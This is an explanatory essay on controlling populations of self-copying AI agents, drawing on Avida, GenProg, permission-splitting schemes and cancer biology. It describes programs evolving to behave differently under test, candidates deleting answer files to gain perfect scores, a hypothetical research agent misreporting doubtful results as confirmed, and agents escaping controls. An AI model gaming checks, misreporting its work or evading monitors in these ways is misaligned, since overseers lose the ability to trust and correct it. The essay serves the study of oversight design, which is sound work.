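*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes applying these methods to the goals of AI agents by giving each agent a signed stack of goals. At the top are safety rules that no agent can change. Below them are the agent's founding mission, its owner's goal, an improvement goal that the agent may derive from experience, and its current task. A lower layer may narrow a higher one but not override it.

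Each new agent gets a goal signed by the owner. It can inherit tested skills and prompts from its parents, but not their private conversations. The agents don't control the tests, the records or the signing keys, which also means that the system checking them is not part of their lineage.

The weak point is the layer that agents can write. An agent may adopt a new improvement goal without asking permission if the goal stays within its mission, adds no permissions, has a measurable result, is limited in time or budget, and is reversible. "Raise the share of reports that reviewers accept this month" might seem to meet all these conditions, yet it could lead the research agent to count doubtful results as confirmed. A signature can show that the mission is unchanged, but someone still has to judge whether the new goal serves it.

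Yang presents a design and reports no implementation, so there are no results over generations.

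## Methods that control which copies reproduce, and how well they work

Exact copying can't protect the parts of an agent that are supposed to change, but the operator can still try to prevent copies that have lost the goal from reproducing. An experiment in Avida shows that such a filter can fail even against very simple programs.

### Programs that evolved to pass a test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes how Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, tried to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He was studying how programs come to tolerate mutations, and gains in speed made the results hard to interpret. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

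Copying speeds stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and that programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers. They passed the test because it deleted only programs that copied themselves too fast. In the main environment, where the inputs varied, they copied themselves at full speed.

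Mutations produced many kinds of fast program, and the test removed all of them except those that happened to stop when the familiar numbers appeared. This required no awareness of the test. Any reliable difference between a test and ordinary work can act as a signal in the same way.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main one. This helped, but speeds kept rising. Programs now only sometimes performed the functions that earned them processor time. A program that performed a function half the time had an even chance of seeming slow in the test, and if it passed, it copied itself faster than its rivals. The system tested programs only when they had a new mutation, so it never tested exact copies of a program that had passed by luck.

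Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds along each lineage and deleting, while the population was running, any program that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Because he now measured speed in the running population, a program could not appear slow while actually copying quickly. A lucky result in one test also no longer protected a program's descendants.

Comparing copies with distant ancestors also reveals gradual decline. If the operator lets each copy of the research agent recheck 1% fewer doubtful results than its parent, the recheck rate can fall from 90% to 33% after 100 generations without any copy failing its comparison with its parent.

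Ofria had an unusually easy trait to measure, because a program benefits from fast copying only when it actually copies itself fast. A research agent that reports doubtful results as confirmed, by contrast, benefits only while nobody notices. To detect this, the operator would have to recheck a random sample of the agent's real reports and combine the results from related copies. Suppose an inherited fault spoils 2% of reports, and the operator rechecks 20 reports from each copy. A single faulty copy has a 67% chance of showing no errors. But 50 copies that inherited the fault will show about 20 errors in 1,000 reports, which is hard to miss if the operator knows the copies are related.

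### What it costs to reject harmful changes

Ofria blocked mutations that helped programs reproduce, whereas Covert (2010), in *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations*, blocked mutations that made Avida programs reproduce less well. The system tested each mutant before it entered the population. In some versions of the experiment, the system restored the parent's code if the mutation was harmful. This reduced the total supply of mutations, so in other versions the system replaced the harmful mutation with another random one until it found one that was allowed.

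In each version, 50 populations of up to 10,000 programs evolved for about 45,000 generations. In all five versions that blocked harmful mutations, the programs ended up significantly less successful than in populations that allowed them. At least one population in each of these versions did as well as the best unrestricted ones, so the restriction slowed adaptation but didn't prevent it. Blocking only lethal mutations made no significant difference. An operator therefore loses little by discarding copies that can't reproduce.

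Harmful mutations were useful because some became beneficial in combination with a later mutation, like the loss of a simple function that preceded EQU. This was very rare. Covert found only 36 such mutations in the 50 unrestricted populations. Only 11 of them were necessary for further evolution, and nobody could have predicted which ones. The benefit shrank or disappeared when mutation was much more or much less frequent (Covert, Lenski and colleagues, 2013, *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution*). In a simulation of RNA molecules, mutations that were harmful at first accumulated almost as fast as beneficial ones without holding back adaptation (Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers, 2006, *From Bad to Good*).

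Programs had less to gain from evading Covert's test than from evading Ofria's. A program that seemed harmless in Covert's test but copied itself slowly would usually leave few descendants anyway, whereas Ofria's test deleted the programs that would have left the most. Evading a filter is useful when the filter removes programs that selection favors. The operator of the research agents would be using such a filter if hasty agents multiply fastest and the operator tries to remove them.

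Rejecting every copy that does worse than its parent could also keep the research agents from finding better methods. For example, a copy might try a new way of checking calculations that makes more mistakes until a later copy corrects one step. Gong and colleagues recommend keeping proposed changes in separate branches until someone has tested them. Copies in a branch could get worse for several generations, as long as only good ones left it. But the branch is also a test environment, so the operator would still have to watch the copies after they leave.

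### Choosing parents by more than their performance

An operator who decides which agents reproduce can select for the goal as well as for performance. The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high benchmark scores. When Hintze selected a population only for low resource use in training, it died out.

Adding the goal to the score may not be enough to preserve it. Suppose a careful research agent writes 60 reports a week and rechecks 90% of doubtful results, while a hasty one writes 120 reports and rechecks 50%. If the operator gives one point per report and one per percentage point of doubtful results rechecked, the hasty agent scores 170 and the careful one 150. The extra reports outweigh the lower recheck rate, much as the reward for EQU outweighed the loss of simpler functions in Avida. If the operator instead requires every parent to recheck at least 85% of doubtful results, the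 hasty agent can't become a parent however many reports it writes.

Gong and colleagues propose a way to measure whether a selection rule favours risky agents. The operator subtracts the average risk of all candidates from the average risk of the chosen ones. If two candidates take harmful actions in 10% and 30% of tests, their average is 20%, so a rule that always picks the second has a selection effect of ten percentage points. The operator must therefore keep the rejected candidates and test them the same way as the chosen ones.

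Any such measurement needs protection from the agents it measures, because a single agent that can tamper with the test can spoil selection for the whole population. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software and favours candidates that pass more tests. When one project limited programs' processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used almost none. In another project, a candidate deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the scoring program then gave perfect marks to that candidate and its rivals.

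### Limits on the number of copies

The number of faulty copies depends on how fast the population grows as well as on how well the operator removes them. Suppose one new copy in 1,000 has a heritable fault, and the operator removes enough faulty copies that each leaves only 0.5 successors on average. In a steady population of 1,000, each generation brings one new fault and half as many inherited ones as there were faulty copies before. The number of faulty copies, F, settles where

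F = 1 + 0.5F,

which gives two faulty copies, or 0.2% of the population.

Now suppose the population starts with 1,000 sound agents and doubles every generation because each agent survives and makes one copy. Generation t has 1,000 × 2^t agents, so their copies contain about 2^t new faults:

F(t + 1) = 0.5F(t) + 2^t.

After ten generations there are about 683 faulty copies among 1,024,000 agents. Their share is 0.07%, lower than in the steady population, because sound agents double while removal slows the growth of faulty ones. The growing population is no worse per report if a fault causes a few bad reports, but it is far more dangerous if one faulty copy can do serious damage by itself.

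A growing population also has more chances to produce a fault that removal can't handle. Ten generations of doubling produce 1,023 new faults, while the steady population produces ten. If one fault in 10,000 also hides the copy from the operator, the chance of such a fault is about 10% in the growing population and 0.1% in the steady one.

Removal has to keep the average number of successors per faulty copy below one. With an average of 0.9, the population would settle at ten faulty copies instead of two. If the average were above one, faulty copies would multiply despite the removals.

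Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, finds a similar threshold for agents that ask permission to start others. If each agent makes b requests and the operator approves a share p of them, each agent starts pb others on average. The population dies out without further refusals if this average is below one, which for five requests per agent means an approval rate below 20%. At higher rates, only a limit on the total number of agents started can contain the growth.

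The operator can also limit the number of generations and start new lineages from the saved original. With a limit of ten generations, a variant that leaves 10% more offspring than its rivals can grow only from 0.1% of the population to about 0.26%. But a variant that leaves twice as many would still reach about half, so this limit is too loose for large advantages. The generation count also has to be outside the agents' control. If each copy kept the count in its own notes, a copy that reset it to zero could keep reproducing after the others had stopped.

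### Approval for each copy

Müller and colleagues demand central control of AI reproduction and also want to change selection pressures so that deception is no longer an advantage. Under the strictest form of central control, each copy would need individual approval before it could start. This would work only on computers where agents can't start copies without permission.

The number of approvals is also a problem. If a population starts at 1,000 agents and doubles each generation, the tenth generation alone requires 512,000 approvals. People can't examine that many copies carefully, so software would have to approve most of them, and agents could evolve to pass the software's checks, as Ofria's programs did.

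Gong and colleagues argue that the authority to approve a change should be separate from the ability to propose it. They warn that a second checker is not independent if it has the same blind spots as the first. For instance, two language models with similar training might both approve a research agent whose reports look thorough. A change to the approval process itself needs approval from someone whose authority the change can't affect.

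### Permissions that do not grow by inheritance

An operator who can't check every copy's goal can still limit what the copies can do. Many agents currently pass all their permissions to the helpers they start. *AuthorityLens* (2026) examined several coding agents and found that helpers in Codex have the same permissions as the main agent that started them. In one set-up of OpenCode, even a helper meant only to explore code can do everything the main agent can. Gemini's coding agent, by contrast, limits one of its helpers to reading files.

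*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that copies can be unsafe together even if each one is acceptable on its own. If an agent that may spend 100 units of money produces two successors, and each inherits the same limit, together they can spend 200. Similarly, if one successor may read confidential data and the other may send messages to outsiders, together they could leak the data, although neither could alone.

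In Zhu and Wang's system, copying divides permissions. The successors' budgets can't add up to more than their parent has left, and the parent loses its own permissions at the moment its successors receive theirs. For the whole lineage,

amount spent so far + budgets of all active copies ≤ original grant.

If the research agent's lineage has 1,000 hours of computing in total and the first agent has used 300 when it splits into two, the successors share the remaining 700, equally or unequally. In Zhu and Wang's test version, two active copies also can't hold the same permission, so only one successor could submit reports.

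The system also has rules for withdrawing permissions and restoring old versions:

- Each copy's identity includes a marker for every ancestor. If the operator revokes an ancestor's marker, all its descendants lose their permissions, including a grandchild that was offline at the time.
- If the operator restores an earlier version of an agent, the system treats it as a new generation. It doesn't get back the budget that the lineage has already spent.
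- A successor can't approve itself. Approval from other programs under the same control doesn't count either.

Zhu and Wang proved that these limits hold under ten assumptions. The most demanding one is that every action that needs permission must pass through a trusted program that the agents can't alter or avoid. Their test version made the right decision in all 64 runs of 32 prepared cases, and the cases also worked with a mutation taken from the Darwin Gödel Machine. The test version doesn't verify who makes a request, which a real system would have to do.

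*L3M* (2026) describes a system in which the parent keeps running, lends resources to its children and gets them back when they stop. The system refuses any request to give a child more permissions than its parent has. Starting other agents is itself a permission with three levels: an agent may start none, only children that stop when their job is done, or children that continue. An operator could therefore let the research agent start helpers without letting those helpers start lineages of their own.

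Giving each lineage a fixed total of computing time weakens selection for rapid copying, because an agent that makes more copies has to divide the same hours among them. That selection returns if the operator gives new hours to the lineages that have written the most reports, since hasty lineages will then receive more. A fixed total also doesn't preserve a goal, because a copy that has begun to count doubtful results as confirmed can spend its whole share on misleading reports.

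### How bodies control their cells

An animal's cells descend from a single fertilized egg, and most of them could reproduce faster than is good for the animal. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes cancer as a form of cheating in which cells break the body's rules and gain a reproductive advantage over other cells. The paper uses "cheating" to describe the effect, without suggesting that the cells have a strategy.

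Bodies use several of the same controls as the operator of an agent population:

| In the body | In a population of agents |
|---|---|
| Several separate checks must allow a cell to divide | Several checkers must approve a copy |
| Faulty cells stop dividing or destroy themselves | A copy that fails a check stops itself |
| The immune system removes dangerous cells | An outside monitor removes faulty copies |
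| Only some cells can keep renewing themselves | Only some agents may start copies |

Restricting which cells can reproduce is perhaps the most useful of these methods for the research agent. According to *Cancer, collapse, and the politics of somatic evolution* (2026), stem cells divide under tight control in protected places, while their offspring take on specialized work and eventually disappear. A dangerous mutation in a short-lived cell therefore has little time to spread. The operator could similarly keep a few well-tested research agents whose only job is to start workers, and prevent the workers from starting copies. A worker that learned a bad habit would then not pass it on unless its notes reached other agents.

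This arrangement also makes it worthwhile to inspect the protected agents most closely. If ten of them start 10,000 workers, a fault in one could affect about 1,000 workers, while a fault that arises in a worker affects only that worker.

The body's controls are good but not perfect. Aktipis and colleagues report cancer in almost all groups of vertebrates, and in 2.8% of the mammals in a collection of more than 9,000 vertebrate post-mortems. Whales and elephants have less cancer than their many cells and cell divisions would suggest, which biologists call *Peto's paradox*. Control can therefore keep up with a larger population, though it had a very long time to evolve in these animals.

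Natural selection also favours bodies that control their cells well, because an animal that dies of cancer when young leaves no offspring. Agent populations get this protection only if people shut down the populations that fail and copy the controls of those that succeed. Selection among bodies is weaker after the age of reproduction, and an operator who judges agent populations only by their first few months might similarly favour controls that fail later. A cancer usually dies with the body it grows in, but an agent that escapes one operator's controls might keep running on another computer.

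### Safety and adaptability

Covert's experiments show that control over reproduction can slow adaptation. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, consider this conflict for open-ended search, which keeps producing new kinds of solution instead of optimizing one fixed objective. They compare two societies that want to develop the same technology. One lets scientists study anything and share everything, so it may also discover and spread new weapons. The other may never develop the technology, because a central agency decides what scientists may study and share.

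Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations by choosing which ones reproduced. But cane toads introduced to Australia to control pests caused great ecological damage without solving the problem, and an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees". Both the toads and the bees bred outside human control. These cases suggest that operators should make any changes to agents' behavior while they can still decide which agents reproduce.

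Testing can be dangerous. Ecoffet and colleagues want search methods that find good solutions without ever trying catastrophic ones, such as a robot controller that damages the robot. An operator who lets agents get worse for several generations in a separate branch would need such a method, or a branch isolated well enough that failures inside it do no harm.

The controls also need to change with the agents. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that limits on an open-ended system may stop working as the system develops. For example, a test written for agents that recheck calculations would be of little use for checking descendants that design experiments. Someone then has to write a new test, and a mistake in it could change which goal the lineage keeps.

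Ecoffet and colleagues question whether fidelity is always desirable. Evolution selected humans only for survival and reproduction, but people also pursue justice, friendship and knowledge, sometimes at the cost of having children. The researchers consider this departure from evolution's "goal" the source of nearly everything of moral worth. A designer who hopes for a similar result from artificial evolution would not want every descendant to keep its ancestor's goal. This argument is weaker for the research agent, whose operator wants its descendants to do the particular job it was given. It also doesn't show that other lineages would depart from their goals in a good direction.

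How much a lineage loses under control therefore depends on its job and on the method of control. The research agents only need to check results reliably, so they can do without most of the discoveries that come from free variation. They can still try new methods under limits on budgets and on the right to start copies, but not under a rule that rejects every copy that does worse than its parent. A lineage that had to invent new materials would lose more under strict control, and Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations for such open-ended work.
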